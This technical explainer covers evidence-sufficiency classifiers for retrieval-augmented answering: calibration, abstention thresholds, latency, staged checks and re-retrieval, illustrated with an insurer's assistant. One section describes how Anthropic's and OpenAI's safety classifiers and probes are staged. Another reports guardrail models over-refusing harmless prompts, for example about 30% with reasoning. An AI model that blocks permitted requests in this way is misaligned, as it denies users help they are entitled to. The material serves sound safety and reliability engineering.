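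In papers from 1957 and 1970, C. K. Chow worked out this kind of rule for machines that read printed characters. It became known as the reject option, because the machine could reject a character and leave it for manual inspection. If the penalty is 1 for an error and d for a rejection, the best policy is to reject whenever the most likely character has a probability below 1 − d. This is the same threshold as 1 − R/F, with d = R/F.

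The rule extends to three evidence states, where a false pass on conflicting passages may be worse than one on insufficient passages. *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* (Chandrasekaran, 2026) gives the general form, in which a table lists a cost C(y, a) for each true state y and action a, and the operator tries to minimise the average cost over all cases. For a single case, this means adding up each action's costs, weighted by the probability of each state, and choosing the action with the smallest total.

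The operator has to supply the costs. For this reason, *Marimba* (2026), which describes a decision model for speech, leaves the threshold to the application and requires a cost table, an escalation path and a review policy before deployment. A false pass does not always lead to a wrong answer, because the generator may still decline or answer correctly, and F should reflect this. If a wrong fee costs the insurer £50 and 60% of false passes lead to one, F is £30. R should include more than reviewers' pay, because reviewers also make mistakes and have limited time.

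### Turning a score into a probability

The cost rule needs calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 90% of the cases with p near 0.9 should have sufficient evidence. RINSE's total score is not a probability, and neural networks often produce probabilities that are too high. The operator therefore has to fit a correction on labelled cases.

Temperature scaling, a common correction, divides the model's raw scores by a single number before converting them to probabilities. A number above 1 makes the model less confident. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve that maps a score to a probability, which would suit a single score like RINSE's. Isotonic regression allows any curve that never falls, so it can more easily fit noise in a small sample.

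*Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) applies temperature scaling to Laya, a small public model that reads a text and chooses among given options. It fits a separate temperature for each combination of question type and number of options. The temperature was 1.33 for multiple-choice questions with three to five options and 2.10 for those with eleven or more, so Laya's raw confidence was too high, especially when it had many options. The recipe fits both temperatures and thresholds on some cases and checks them on others. Its code also abstains on any group of questions that has no threshold yet. This is a sensible default when an insurer adds a new product line, because nobody has checked the classifier on questions about it.

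Expected calibration error is the usual measure of how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. It is the average gap between the two across groups of cases with similar stated confidence, weighted by group size. The result depends on how the groups are drawn, and a small average can hide a large gap near the threshold, where it matters most. *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* (2026) therefore reports several versions of the measure, including one that shows whether the model is overconfident or underconfident.

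A well-calibrated classifier can still be useless. If 70% of all cases have sufficient evidence, a classifier that always outputs 0.7 is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell any two cases apart. A classifier can also rank cases well but be poorly calibrated. The main model in *Verdict* (2026) makes several decisions about one text. It ranked these decisions well by confidence, but its calibration error of 0.156 was worse than that of a smaller model that could handle fewer decisions automatically. Ranking limits how good a trade-off any threshold can achieve, while calibration lets the operator calculate the right threshold from the consequences of answering wrongly and of holding back. If the scores rank cases well but are poorly calibrated, the operator can still choose a threshold by testing several on past cases, as long as it also works on other cases.

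### Deferral as a label

Chow's rule adds a threshold to a finished classifier. Developers can instead train the classifier on examples it should defer, making deferral one of its labels. Chandrasekaran, who works for Simple Machine Mind, does this in EvaluatorDPT, which the company built with the labels YES, NO and TBD.

EvaluatorDPT was trained mainly on public datasets of sentence pairs. Each pair is labeled YES if the first sentence supports the second, NO if it contradicts it, and TBD if it does neither. For example, "The manager approved one new project this quarter" does not establish whether the manager approved all new projects, so the label is TBD.

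On 44,597 test cases, the model's accuracy was 0.826. Its F1 score was 0.831 for YES, 0.849 for NO and 0.796 for TBD. Of the 14,064 cases it should have deferred, it labelled 1,729 YES and 1,143 NO, about a fifth. Its average confidence in the wrong YES labels was 0.74, so a threshold of 0.7 would still let many of them through. The calibration error on the validation data was 0.034 in the stored report but 0.041 when calculated with a second script, so the figure can depend on the method. The second script also gave 0.041 on the test data.

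These results show that a model can learn to defer, but not whether this works better than a confidence threshold. EvaluatorDPT has a macro-F1 of 0.825 with all three labels, against 0.495 when Chandrasekaran forces the same model to choose YES or NO. But the forced version must score zero on TBD, which is the right label for almost a third of the cases. A fairer comparison would use a separate two-label model with a confidence threshold, which Chandrasekaran leaves to future work.

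The two methods also work together. When Chandrasekaran withheld the 10% of cases with the least confident labels, macro-F1 on the rest rose to 0.863. Three ways of measuring confidence gave nearly the same result. Thresholds are still necessary after training because picking the most probable label treats all errors as equally serious. An operator can raise the threshold for YES without retraining the model.

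The published rule can return a label that misses its own threshold, because it returns the most probable label if any label clears its threshold. Suppose YES needs 0.9 and NO needs 0.4, and the model gives YES 0.55 and NO 0.42. NO clears its threshold, so the rule returns YES, even though 0.55 is below the 0.9 that YES needs. An operator with unequal thresholds should check that the label the system is about to act on clears its own threshold.

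EvaluatorDPT would need changes to serve as an evidence classifier. It reads at most 128 tokens, too few for five or ten passages, and its NO label means that the text contradicts a statement, not that passages contradict each other. The router from Huq and colleagues is closer to what a RAG system needs because it has separate labels for insufficient and conflicting evidence.

### What caution costs in coverage

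Huq and colleagues measured what happens when the system acts only on the router's most confident verdicts. The table shows averages over 12 models. The averages in the first row come from each model's separate results.

| Share of verdicts kept | Accuracy | False answer rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.82 | 0.10 |
| 80% | 0.888 | 0.046 |
| 50% | 0.943 | 0.013 |

Setting aside the least certain fifth of the verdicts more than halves the false answer rate. The share of questions answered is smaller than the share of verdicts kept, because a confident verdict of "insufficient" counts as kept even though the system then holds the answer back. Only a third of the test cases had sufficient evidence, so a system that kept half the verdicts would answer far fewer than half the questions.

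A strict threshold also cannot make up for a weak classifier. The router for the smallest model, Falcon-H1-Tiny, had an accuracy of 0.833 with half its verdicts set aside. The router for Qwen3-Instruct had an accuracy of 0.89 with none set aside and 0.963 with a fifth set aside.

Coverage falls further when an answer depends on several decisions. In *Verdict*, each case required five decisions, and only 19 to 27% of cases had all five above the threshold. For comparison, if five independent checks each pass 76% of the time, all five pass only 25% of the time. A customer's message about a fee, a deadline and a refund is therefore more likely to end up in the review queue than one about the fee alone.

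To keep more of the answers that a model gets right despite insufficient context, Joren and colleagues combined the sufficiency label from FLAMe, their cheaper judge, with the generator's estimate of whether its answer was correct. A logistic regression used both to predict wrong answers, and the system abstained when the combined score fell below a threshold.

Joren and colleagues compared combining the sufficiency label and the generator's confidence with using confidence alone, at equal coverage. On HotpotQA, the combination raised the share of correct answers by over 10% for Gemma 27B at the strictest thresholds, and by over 5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro when it answered about 70% of the questions. It made no difference for Gemma 27B on MuSiQue, where the fitted formula gave the sufficiency label a weight of zero. Gemma was right on only 18.4% of those questions, so its confidence probably already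 predicted most of the errors.

This method saves no generation time, because the generator must finish an answer before rating it. For open models, Joren and colleagues sampled 20 answers per question and asked the model five times whether the answer was correct. An operator could reserve this method for the middle band, where the evidence classifier is unsure.

### How the base rate changes the result

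Chen and colleagues also tested RINSE as a gate in front of the 12 generators they had told to decline unanswerable questions. They set its threshold on training data and used the same 600 test cases, half of them with sufficient evidence. Averaged over the generators, the share of cases that got an answer fell from 0.636 to 0.511 when the evidence was insufficient and from 0.861 to 0.783 when it was sufficient. The gate therefore stopped about a fifth of the unsupported answers and about an eleventh of the supported ones.

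Whether that is a good trade depends on the base rate, which is the share of live questions that lack evidence. Suppose 1,000 questions arrive and 30% of them lack evidence:

- Unsupported answers stopped: 300 × (0.636 − 0.511) = 37.5
- Supported answers lost: 700 × (0.861 − 0.783) = 54.6

The gate stops about 38 unsupported answers but also holds back about 55 supported ones. It is worth using only if a false pass is at least 1.5 times as harmful as a false hold (54.6 / 37.5). This ratio is very different at other base rates.

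| Questions lacking evidence | Unsupported answers stopped | Supported answers lost | Cost ratio needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 63 | 39 | 0.6 |
| 30% | 38 | 55 | 1.5 |
| 10% | 13 | 70 | 5.6 |
| 5% | 6 | 74 | 12 |

On the balanced test set, the gate looks worthwhile even if a false hold is somewhat worse than a false pass. If only 5% of questions lack evidence, it holds back about 12 supported answers for every unsupported one it stops. That might still be acceptable for questions about drug doses, but probably not for most questions about an insurance policy. If both mistakes are equally bad, the gate is worthwhile only when more than about 38% of questions lack evidence.

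The calculation leaves out the time the gate saves by not calling the generator, which was 13.3% of generation time in the test and would be less with fewer insufficient cases. The test also covers only one threshold. An operator who sees few insufficient cases should hold back only the cases with the lowest scores, and the published figures do not show how well RINSE would perform at such a threshold.

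A better classifier lowers the break-even ratio but still loses some supported answers. The router for Qwen3-Instruct wrongly held back 15% of the answerable cases and let through 8% of those it should have stopped. If 5% of questions were unanswerable and the generator otherwise answered everything, the router would stop 46 unsupported answers per 1,000 questions and lose about 143 supported ones. The break-even ratio would then be about 3, assuming the router does as well on live questions as on its artificial test cases.

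Calibrating on a balanced set causes a related error. Suppose a classifier calibrated on equal numbers of sufficient and insufficient cases gives a live case a 20% chance of having sufficient evidence, which is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. If 95% of live questions have sufficient evidence, the odds before looking at the score are 19 to 1 instead of even. The corrected odds are therefore 0.25 × 19 = 4.75, a probability of about 83%. This correction assumes that sufficient and insufficient cases each look the same in live use as they did in the calibration data.

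Operators cannot take the base rate of insufficient context from a benchmark either. Joren and colleagues labelled 22.6% of FreshQA cases and 55.4% of MuSiQue cases as lacking sufficient context. The rate for an insurer's assistant depends on its documents, its retriever and its customers' questions. The operator has to estimate it by labelling a random sample of live cases, including those the system answered.

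### Why confidence can mislead

A threshold on a model's confidence in its answer works only if that confidence falls when the evidence is missing. Khan and T (2026), in *Where in the Input Does a One-Pass Decision Encoder Look?*, tested this on Laya, which in its standard setting reads at most 512 tokens, including the question and the options. They built 1,800-token documents, each with one short decisive passage among irrelevant text, and varied the passage's position and how much text Laya could read.

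When the passage lay beyond the part that Laya read, Laya's accuracy was 26.4%, about the same as guessing. Its average confidence was 0.57, the same as when the passage was within that part. The average was also 0.57 when Khan and T removed the passage altogether. When asked whether a text was positive, negative or neutral, Laya gave the same answer for 90.7% of the documents without evidence.

Fine-tuning Laya on long documents raised its accuracy from 38.5% to 68.4% when the decisive passage was within reach, but it also raised its average confidence to 0.82 when the passage was out of reach. At a confidence threshold of 0.9, the fine-tuned model accepted 59% of the requests whose decisive passage it had not read, and 65% of those answers were wrong. When it had read the passage, 18% of the accepted answers were wrong. An operator who tested the threshold only on short documents could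 therefore find it reliable and miss this failure.

The likely reason is that Laya's probabilities must add up to 1 across the options, and no option stands for missing evidence. A high probability means only that one option looks better than the others. An evidence classifier avoids this problem because it classifies whether the evidence is sufficient, but it too can miss text beyond its length limit. The documents were synthetic and all three versions of Laya shared one design, so the exact figures may not apply to other models.

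Laya's software flags every text that it cuts, so any text that lost its decisive passage is flagged, but so are long texts whose decisive passage came early enough to be read. Khan and T recommend rereading a flagged text with a larger limit or in overlapping pieces instead of rejecting it.

Much larger models can show the same weakness when they state their confidence in words. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) gave GPT-6 Luna legal questions with a list of possible court holdings that sometimes omitted the correct one. When it was missing, Luna chose a wrong holding 60% of the time, with an average stated confidence of 0.91. Its calibration error was 0.29, compared with 0.07 and 0.08 for two specialised decision models. Abstaining below a stated confidence of 0.90 removed many of the wrong choices, so the stated confidence was of some use, but labelled cases were needed to find out that the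 threshold had to be so high.

### What conformal methods guarantee

Conformal prediction sets a threshold with a guaranteed error rate, even if the underlying scores are poorly calibrated. *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* uses this method to choose separately which passages to show as support for a claim and which to show against it.

To set the threshold for supporting passages, the method starts with claims whose supporting passages people have already marked. A scoring model rates how strongly each passage supports its claim, and the method records the highest rating among each claim's marked passages. With 99 such claims and a target of 90%, it sorts these ratings from strongest to weakest and takes the 90th as the threshold. For a new claim, it returns every passage rated at or above that threshold.

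The returned set is guaranteed to contain at least one truly supporting passage at least 90% of the time if the new claim and the 99 old ones are exchangeable, meaning that they could be shuffled together without changing the statistics. The new claim's best supporting passage is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being in the first 90.

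On VitaminC, a dataset of claims with evidence on both sides, the method found a supporting passage for 92.1% of claims at the 90% target and returned an average of 3.26 passages. On FEVER, another fact-checking dataset, it reached only 83.3%, even though its threshold came from other FEVER claims. The largest shortfall was on the refuting side, where it reached 67.3% against a target of 80%. A likely cause is that claims about different Wikipedia pages differ too much to count as exchangeable.

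The guarantee also applies only if the retrieved passages include a supporting one, which is what an evidence classifier has to determine. The guarantee does not cover the method's final verdict on whether the passages support the claim. In a small live test with 60 questions, the method abstained on none of the 142 generated claims that had no evidence for or against them in the retrieved passages. The method is therefore better suited to choosing passages for a reviewer to read than to deciding whether the system should answer.

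An operator could use the same argument to set the threshold of an evidence classifier. With 99 labelled cases of insufficient evidence, the system would answer only when a new case scored higher than the 90th-lowest of their scores. At most 10% of new insufficient cases would get through, however common such cases were, as long as they were exchangeable with the labelled ones. The guarantee would not limit false holds, so a weak classifier could meet it by withholding answers to most of the questions that the documents do answer. The guarantee would fail if the new cases lacked evidence in a different way, for example if the operator had collected only questions on unrelated subjects and customers asked about a fee that the policy never mentions.

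## Running the classifier in the live request path

An evidence classifier runs on every question, so every customer waits for it, even when the documents contain a complete answer. Chen and colleagues timed RINSE, their text-only classifier, on a single data-centre GPU, where it took a median of 36.5 milliseconds (ms) per question. The 12 generators in their test were all slower, with medians of 92 to 855 ms to write an answer of up to 24 tokens, or about one sentence.

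For one question in 20, however, RINSE took 603 ms or more, which is longer than 11 of the 12 generators typically needed for a short answer. If these delays occur independently, a customer who asks ten questions has a 40% chance of at least one such delay (1 − 0.95¹⁰). An operator therefore needs to know the 95th percentile as well as the median.

The reranker, a model with 118 million parameters that matches parts of the question with the passages, accounts for 465 of the 603 ms. RINSE's largest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, takes 29.0 ms. The reranker is probably slower because it compares many parts of the question with every passage, while the larger model makes one pass over at most five passages. The timing test had 342 cases, a sixth of them from NeoQA, where a question can come with up to 120 passages. The slowest 5% is only about 17 cases, and many of them may come from NeoQA.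 An operator who retrieves five or ten passages would probably see shorter delays.

Heavy traffic adds to the wait. One GPU handled at most 17.4 cases per second, so a service that receives 50 questions per second at its busiest would need at least three GPUs to avoid a growing queue.

### Why writing takes longer than reading

A classifier's speed depends heavily on whether it has to write text. A language model can process a whole prompt at once, but it writes one token at a time, with another pass through the model for each. When Chen and colleagues had a 1.5-billion-parameter model write out its judgement, it took a median of 5,566 ms. The same model took 31.8 ms when they only compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as its next word. The faster version also read shorter extracts, but that probably explains little of the difference. A 7-billion-parameter model took 44.3 ms without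 writing anything.

Classifiers of harmful content show a similar gap. In *Do Encoders Suffice?*, Jeon, Medler and colleagues (2026) compared encoders, which read a text in one pass and output a score, with decoders, which write their verdict. They timed three models on 100 conversations, one at a time.

| Model | Median (ms) | 95th percentile (ms) | 99th percentile (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ettin-150M (encoder) | 15.7 | 17.1 | 17.5 |
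| Ettin-400M (encoder) | 19.7 | 21.7 | 24.0 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B (decoder) | 917 | 1,197 | 1,355 |

The encoders' slowest times are close to their medians, so they are easy to plan for. But Llama Guard 4 is 80 times the size of the smaller encoder, so the comparison does not show how much of the speed gap comes from the type of model. The results from Chen and colleagues suggest that a decoder can also be fast if it does not have to generate text.

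The slower model, Llama Guard 4, missed 66% of the harmful cases, compared with 42% for the smaller encoder and 15% for the larger one. However, only about 30% of the larger encoder's alarms were correct. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a large general model given detailed instructions, had the best balance, with 21% of harmful cases missed and 74% of its alarms correct. These rates are rougher than the timings because the reference labels describe the prompts, while the classifiers judged the responses. Jeon and colleagues recommend encoders as a first filter, with a larger model for the difficult cases.

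### In series or in parallel

The simplest arrangement is to run the check in series, starting the generator only after the classifier has finished. This adds the check's time to every answered question but avoids generation entirely when the system holds a question back. If a check takes 36.5 ms and an answer takes 500 ms, the check reduces total computing time when the system holds back more than 7.3% of questions (36.5 / 500). The break-even share is lower for longer answers.

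The operator can also run the classifier and generator in parallel and withhold the answer until the verdict arrives. The customer then waits only for the slower one, so a 603 ms check adds 103 ms to a 500 ms answer. But the system generates an answer to every question, even when it withholds the answer, so this approach suits a slow check better than a fast one. As a compromise, the operator can give the classifier a 50 ms head start and start the generator if there is no verdict by then. At RINSE's speed, more than half of the checks would finish within that time.

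The activation router from Huq and colleagues needs neither arrangement if the operator hosts the generator. The generator must process the whole prompt before it can write its first word, and the router reuses a vector from that step. The only extra work is a logistic regression, which takes about 25,000 arithmetic operations for a vector of 4,096 numbers and three evidence states. By comparison, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, estimate that a 4-billion-parameter model needs about 8 billion operations per token.

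Huq and colleagues therefore say the router adds no computation at inference. This is true when the generator answers from the same prompt. If the router holds the question back, the system has already processed the prompt and avoids only generating the answer. If the router triggers another search, the generator has to process a new prompt.

Filters for harmful content often must keep running while the generator writes, because harmful text can appear partway through an answer. The classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers++* check the answer in batches of tokens as it grows. An evidence classifier needs to run only once per search, since the passages do not change during generation.

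### A cheap check followed by a slower one

An operator can also run a small, fast classifier on every question and send only the cases it flags to a larger, slower one. *Jev-LiteMAS* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the cost of such a two-stage check. The paper uses it for reviewing the work of cooperating AI agents, but it applies equally to retrieved evidence.

Let π be the base rate, the share of live questions with insufficient or conflicting evidence. Let r be the share of these bad cases that the first stage flags, and f the share of good cases that it flags by mistake. The share of all questions that reach the second stage is:

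ρ = πr + (1 − π)f

If the first stage costs C₁ per question and the second C₂, the average cost per question is C₁ + ρC₂. This is less than the cost of running the second stage on every question when C₁ < (1 − ρ)C₂. Bad cases that get past the first stage make up π(1 − r) of all questions, and improving the second stage doesn't help catch them because they never reach it.

The next table applies the formula to measured rates. It assumes that 10% of cases are bad and that the second stage costs ten times as much as the first. The first four rows use rates from Wang and colleagues, who planted errors in the agents' work on 150 maths problems and 150 programming tasks. They tested Jev, a commercial model that picks from a list of options, and a small version of Qwen3. The last row uses the rates of the router for Qwen3-Instruct.

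| First stage | Bad cases flagged (r) | Good cases flagged (f) | Sent to second stage | Average cost | Bad cases missed per 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev, maths | 95.3% | 4.0% | 13.1% | 2.3 | 5 |
| Jev, programming | 91.3% | 6.7% | 15.1% | 2.5 | 9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, maths | 61.3% | 0.0% | 6.1% | 1.6 | 39 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, programming | 44.7% | 0.7% | 5.1% | 1.5 | 55 |
| Router, evidence states | 92% | 15% | 22.7% | 3.3 | 8 |

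Every version costs far less than the 10 units it costs to run the second stage on everything. But the cheapest first stage is the most dangerous, because some of its savings come from missing bad cases.

A second stage that reviews only flagged cases can correct false holds, but it can't correct false passes and can add more. In the router's row, the first stage would flag 135 good cases and 92 bad ones per 1,000 questions. If the second stage cleared 90% of the good cases and mistakenly cleared 10% of the bad ones, false holds would fall from 135 to about 14, while false passes would rise from 8 to about 17. The operator should therefore set the first stage to flag more cases than a single classifier would.

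Staging also does little to shorten the longest waits. If 22.7% of questions go through both stages, the 95th-percentile latency falls among those questions, so it includes the slower model's time.

### What the AI companies report

The best public figures on staged checks come from Anthropic's filters for content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the two-stage version that Cunningham and colleagues describe, the first classifier uses about a third as much compute as the second, and about 10% of traffic goes on to the second. If one run of the second classifier is one unit of compute, the first stage averages 0.33 units per request and the second 0.10, so the first accounts for about 77% of the total.

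To reduce compute, they replaced the first classifier with a probe that, like the router, applies a simple formula to the generator's activations. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier. The final score is a weighted average of the probe's and classifier's scores, with slightly more weight on the probe's. Averaging helps because the two tend to make different mistakes. Combining two separate classifiers helped less because they agreed with each other more. This supports pairing a router with a classifier that reads the text, such as RINSE, though nobody has tested that combination.

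| System | Computing cost (earlier design = 100) | Share of live queries refused |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, separate checks on question and answer | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for question and answer together | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The two-stage system used 5.4 times less compute than the single classifier, but part of that saving came from updating the second-stage model, which would have used three times less on its own. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the final system adds about 1% in compute, down from 23.7% for the version in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025).

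In a month-long trial on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the final system flagged 0.05% of queries, or one in 2,000. That is about a third lower than the 0.073% that the 2025 design refused in Cunningham and colleagues' own comparison. They also compare it with the 0.38% originally reported for the 2025 version, which suggests an almost eightfold improvement. The final system refused slightly more than the two-stage system without a probe.

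OpenAI uses a similar design, according to Cunningham and colleagues. A fast classifier first detects whether the content is about biology, and only biology content goes on to a check that uses more compute. An insurer could similarly send every question about fees or claims to the slower classifier, because errors there do more harm. Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) also discusses low-compute probes backed by a language model. It traces the idea to a 2001 method for detecting objects in images, in which a first layer that needed little compute rejected most of the candidates.

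An evidence check is unlikely to match Anthropic's 1%, because very few requests involve weapons, whereas missing evidence can be common. If 30% of questions lacked good evidence, the router would send 38% of all questions to the second stage, about seven times the probe's 5.5%.

The refusal rate can also be high for certain users even when it is low across all traffic. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. A chemistry teacher could therefore be refused far more often than average.

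*No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025) tested filters on harmless prompts that look harmful. The models it tested are older, and all five authors work for Enkrypt AI, which sells some of the filters, including the fastest. Average times ranged from 0.038 seconds for a small classifier to about 8.9 seconds for Mistral Large, a general model, when it reasoned step by step. Reasoning also made Mistral Large more likely to block harmless prompts, lowering its F1 score from 0.951 to 0.825. If every prompt was harmless, it blocked about 9% of them without reasoning and about 30% with it. The three other general models also scored lower on these prompts with reasoning than with a simple instruction.

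A filter that rarely blocks harmless prompts can still miss harmful ones. Microsoft's Azure filter had a perfect score on these harmless prompts but scored only 0.010 on one set of harmful ones, so it seems to have let almost everything through.

### When the check is late or fails

A live system also needs a rule for when the classifier doesn't return a verdict in time. It can let the question through, hold it back, or fall back to something safer. The choice matters even if the classifier never crashes, because with a time limit of 600 ms, RINSE would have missed the deadline on about 5% of the cases in the timing test.

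Without a verdict, the operator knows only how often such questions have sufficient evidence. The table gives the cost of each choice for 50 late cases, using the insurer's figures of £30 for a false pass, £5 for a false hold and £3 for a human review.

| Late cases with sufficient evidence | Let all through | Hold all back | Send all to a reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | £75 | £237.50 | £150 |
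| 70% | £450 | £175 | £150 |

Letting late cases through is the best option if 95% of them have sufficient evidence, but the worst if only 70% do. The operator should measure this share on the late cases, because they are not a random sample. They probably have more passages than usual, and RINSE is less accurate on large sets. A hospital, where a false pass does much more harm, would rarely want to let them through.

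A complete outage needs a separate rule. Reviewers who can handle 50 late cases an hour cannot handle 1,000, so the system needs a standard reply for when the queue is full. The operator faces a similar choice when the system cannot write its log record.

*EvidentialRAG* (2026) describes a RAG system that uses a language model to judge evidence. The system treats an unusable verdict as a sign of high uncertainty, which is a sensible default because it can already handle uncertain evidence. It can answer directly, explain that the sources disagree, or give no definite answer but state what further evidence it would need. The last reply would serve the insurer's customer better than an error message.

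When evidence is missing, the insurer can fall back to showing the customer the retrieved policy pages without a generated answer. This is better than switching to a different model, because no model can find a fee that the passages do not contain. Switching to a weaker model makes sense for harmful content, since a weaker model can do less damage. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model.

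The operator can also fall back to a simpler check by running RINSE without its content reader, which contains the slow reranker. This reduced version ranked 77.9% of pairs correctly, compared with 83.7% for the full version. On SQuAD 2.0, the dataset most like the cancellation-fee question, the reduced version did better, with 71.6% against 68.4%. But the reranker also chooses the five passages for the largest model. Without it, the operator would have to use the retriever's order, and accuracy might fall further.

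How often a check fails to return a usable result depends on the setup. When Chen and colleagues sent 74,841 cases to GPT-6 Luna, only two replies lacked a usable label, and they scored both as insufficient. Jeon and colleagues lost 1,901 of 44,800 responses from four large models, or about 4%, but their prompts were meant to provoke harmful answers, and some services may have blocked them.

The most troublesome failures return a verdict on time with no error message. One older classifier in the comparison by Chen and colleagues had a limit of 4,096 tokens, so it processed only part of the evidence in 13,080 of 17,572 NeoQA cases but still returned a score for each. The system should therefore check whether the evidence fits within the classifier's limit before running the classifier, and treat any verdict on truncated evidence as missing.

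## Retrieving again when the evidence is weak

A verdict of "insufficient" may only mean that the first search used the wrong words, so the system can search again before it holds the answer back. For the customer who asks whether there is a fee for cancelling and how much it is, the loop could run like this:

1. The classifier grades the first passages. They explain how to cancel but never mention a fee, so the verdict is "insufficient".
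2. A language model names what is missing: whether a fee applies, and the amount.
3. The model turns that gap into a new query, such as "cancellation charge amount".
4. The retriever searches again and finds the line "Cancelling before the end date costs £40."
5. The classifier grades the new passages as sufficient, and the generator answers.

If the new passages are also insufficient, the system goes back to step 2, unless it has run out of retries. In *Graph-Based Agentic AI with LangGraph*, Pearson, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) show how to build such a loop. Their program stores the evidence grade and the number of retries, and chooses the next step from them by a fixed rule. In their example, a user asks about a policy called "xyz123" and the retriever finds only weak documents. When the retries run out, the program ends with the status "failed" instead of inventing an answer. They consider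 this correct behaviour.

The fast classifiers described earlier can't do step 2 alone. RINSE returns a score and the activation router returns a label, and neither output shows which fact is missing. A language model usually has to describe what is missing and write the new query, which takes much longer than the check itself.

An early form of this idea is *Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024), often called Corrective RAG. A small model scores each document's relevance to the question, and the system uses the scores to choose one of three actions. According to *Open-Source Reproduction and Explainability Analysis of Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2026), the scores run from −1 to 1, and the original thresholds for PopQA, a question-answering dataset, were 0.59 and −0.99. If any document scores above 0.59, the system keeps the retrieved documents and trims them to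 the relevant parts. If all of them score below −0.99, it discards them and searches the web. Otherwise, it combines the retrieved documents with web results.

Corrective RAG would probably not help the insurer's customer. The passages on how to cancel are highly relevant, so the system would keep them and not search for the fee. Even if it did search the web, it might return another insurer's fee.

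### Which gaps a second search can close

*Beyond Retrieval Failure* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons a passage can be missing. A passage is "unreachable" if no query would make the retriever return it, and "unasked" if some query would, but the system never tried it. One of the paper's examples is the question "Who married the publisher of the abolitionist newspaper The North Star?" Frederick Douglass published the newspaper and married Helen Pitts Douglass. The documents contain both facts, but a search agent (a language model that chooses its own searches) may settle on William Cooper Nell, who only wrote for the newspaper, and spend its remaining searches on Nell's marriage.

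Wei and colleagues tested how many missing passages an agent could recover by searching better, using the same retriever and documents. They gave the agent a checklist of open sub-questions. Each search had to target an open item, and the agent could answer only when none remained. On 1,000 questions from MuSiQue, which require facts from several passages, the number of wrong answers with a required passage missing fell from 382 to 234. With a second retriever, it fell from 383 to 274. Better queries could therefore find many of the missing passages.

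A failed retry doesn't prove that the passage does not exist, although a successful one proves that it was reachable. After three failed searches, the insurer's assistant can tell the customer that it found no information about a fee, but it can't conclude that there is no fee.

Retrying seldom resolves a real conflict, such as the one between the £40 and £60 versions of the policy. The new query would have to search for which version applies, and the system would still need the date this customer signed. If it doesn't have that date, it should ask the customer or a reviewer. When evidence conflicts, rather than being missing, the retry should therefore search for dates or scope, and probably run only once.

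Retrieving again can't find a document that isn't in the collection. The operator can add the document, or at least a page stating that the collection does not cover the topic. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) found in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* that models abstained more often when the search results contained such negative evidence.

### Deciding when to search again

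*TechRAG* (Singh, 2026) describes a system that lets engineers at the tyre maker Goodyear search several thousand technical papers. The system scores the retrieved evidence out of 100. Up to 40 points are for the relevance of the best passages, called retrieval confidence, and the rest are for specific content, the number of different papers, complete metadata and recency.

To stop off-topic passages from collecting points for good metadata, the system multiplies the other four scores by a damping factor:

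damping = max(min(retrieval score / 25, 1), 0.2)

A retrieval score of 10 gives a factor of 10/25 = 0.4. The table shows this case with invented scores, along with scores that the passages on how to cancel might receive.

| Dimension | Maximum | Off-topic passages, undamped | Off-topic passages, damped | Passages on how to cancel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval confidence | 40 | 10 | 10 | 32 |
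| Answer specificity | 25 | 12 | 4.8 | 8 |
| Source diversity | 15 | 10 | 4 | 9 |
| Metadata completeness | 10 | 9 | 3.6 | 9 |
| Recency | 10 | 9 | 3.6 | 9 |
| Total | 100 | 50 | 26 | 67 |

A total below 50 is weak and triggers a retry, 50 to 79 is moderate, and 80 or more is strong. Damping moves the off-topic passages from barely moderate to well within the weak band. Any retrieval score of 14 or less leads to a retry, even if the other scores are perfect. But damping does not affect the passages on how to cancel, because their retrieval score is above 25. They still score 67, although they don't contain the fee. Only the next stage could catch this. In that stage, a language model reads extracts from the evidence and can lower the verdict but not raise it.

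For a retry, a language model writes new search terms based on the missing concepts. The system requires at least 30% of the terms to overlap with the original question. This prevents a search about cancelling a policy from turning into one about making a claim, but it can also reject good rewrites. If the insurer's documents call the fee for cancelling an "early termination charge", the best query shares no words with the customer's question. The system then grades the new evidence and keeps it only if it scores higher than the original evidence.

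Singh estimates that a retry adds about 1.5 seconds. If the evidence is still not strong, the system searches outside databases of academic papers, which takes another 3 to 8 seconds. The benefit is unknown because only one of the six test queries triggered a retry, and its score of 68 was published without an earlier score for comparison. That query took 22.1 seconds, while the two other technical questions took 14.3 and 13.8.

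The Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray research facility in the United States, uses a loop that scores a draft answer instead of the passages alone. Sainju, Jarosz and colleagues (2026), in *A corrective agentic hybrid RAG and an operations-grounded evaluation*, give the formula:

s = 0.4ρ + 0.3g + 0.3c − 0.05n

Here ρ is the relevance of the evidence, g is how well the evidence supports the draft, c is the draft's completeness, and n is the number of names in the draft that the system cannot verify in its fact database. The system searches again if s is below 0.4, if less than half of the retrieved evidence holds up, or if n is at least 3. It searches up to two more times, using a broader query and a different search method. After that, it returns the best draft with a minimum confidence value. An insurer would need another rule to stop such drafts from reaching customers.

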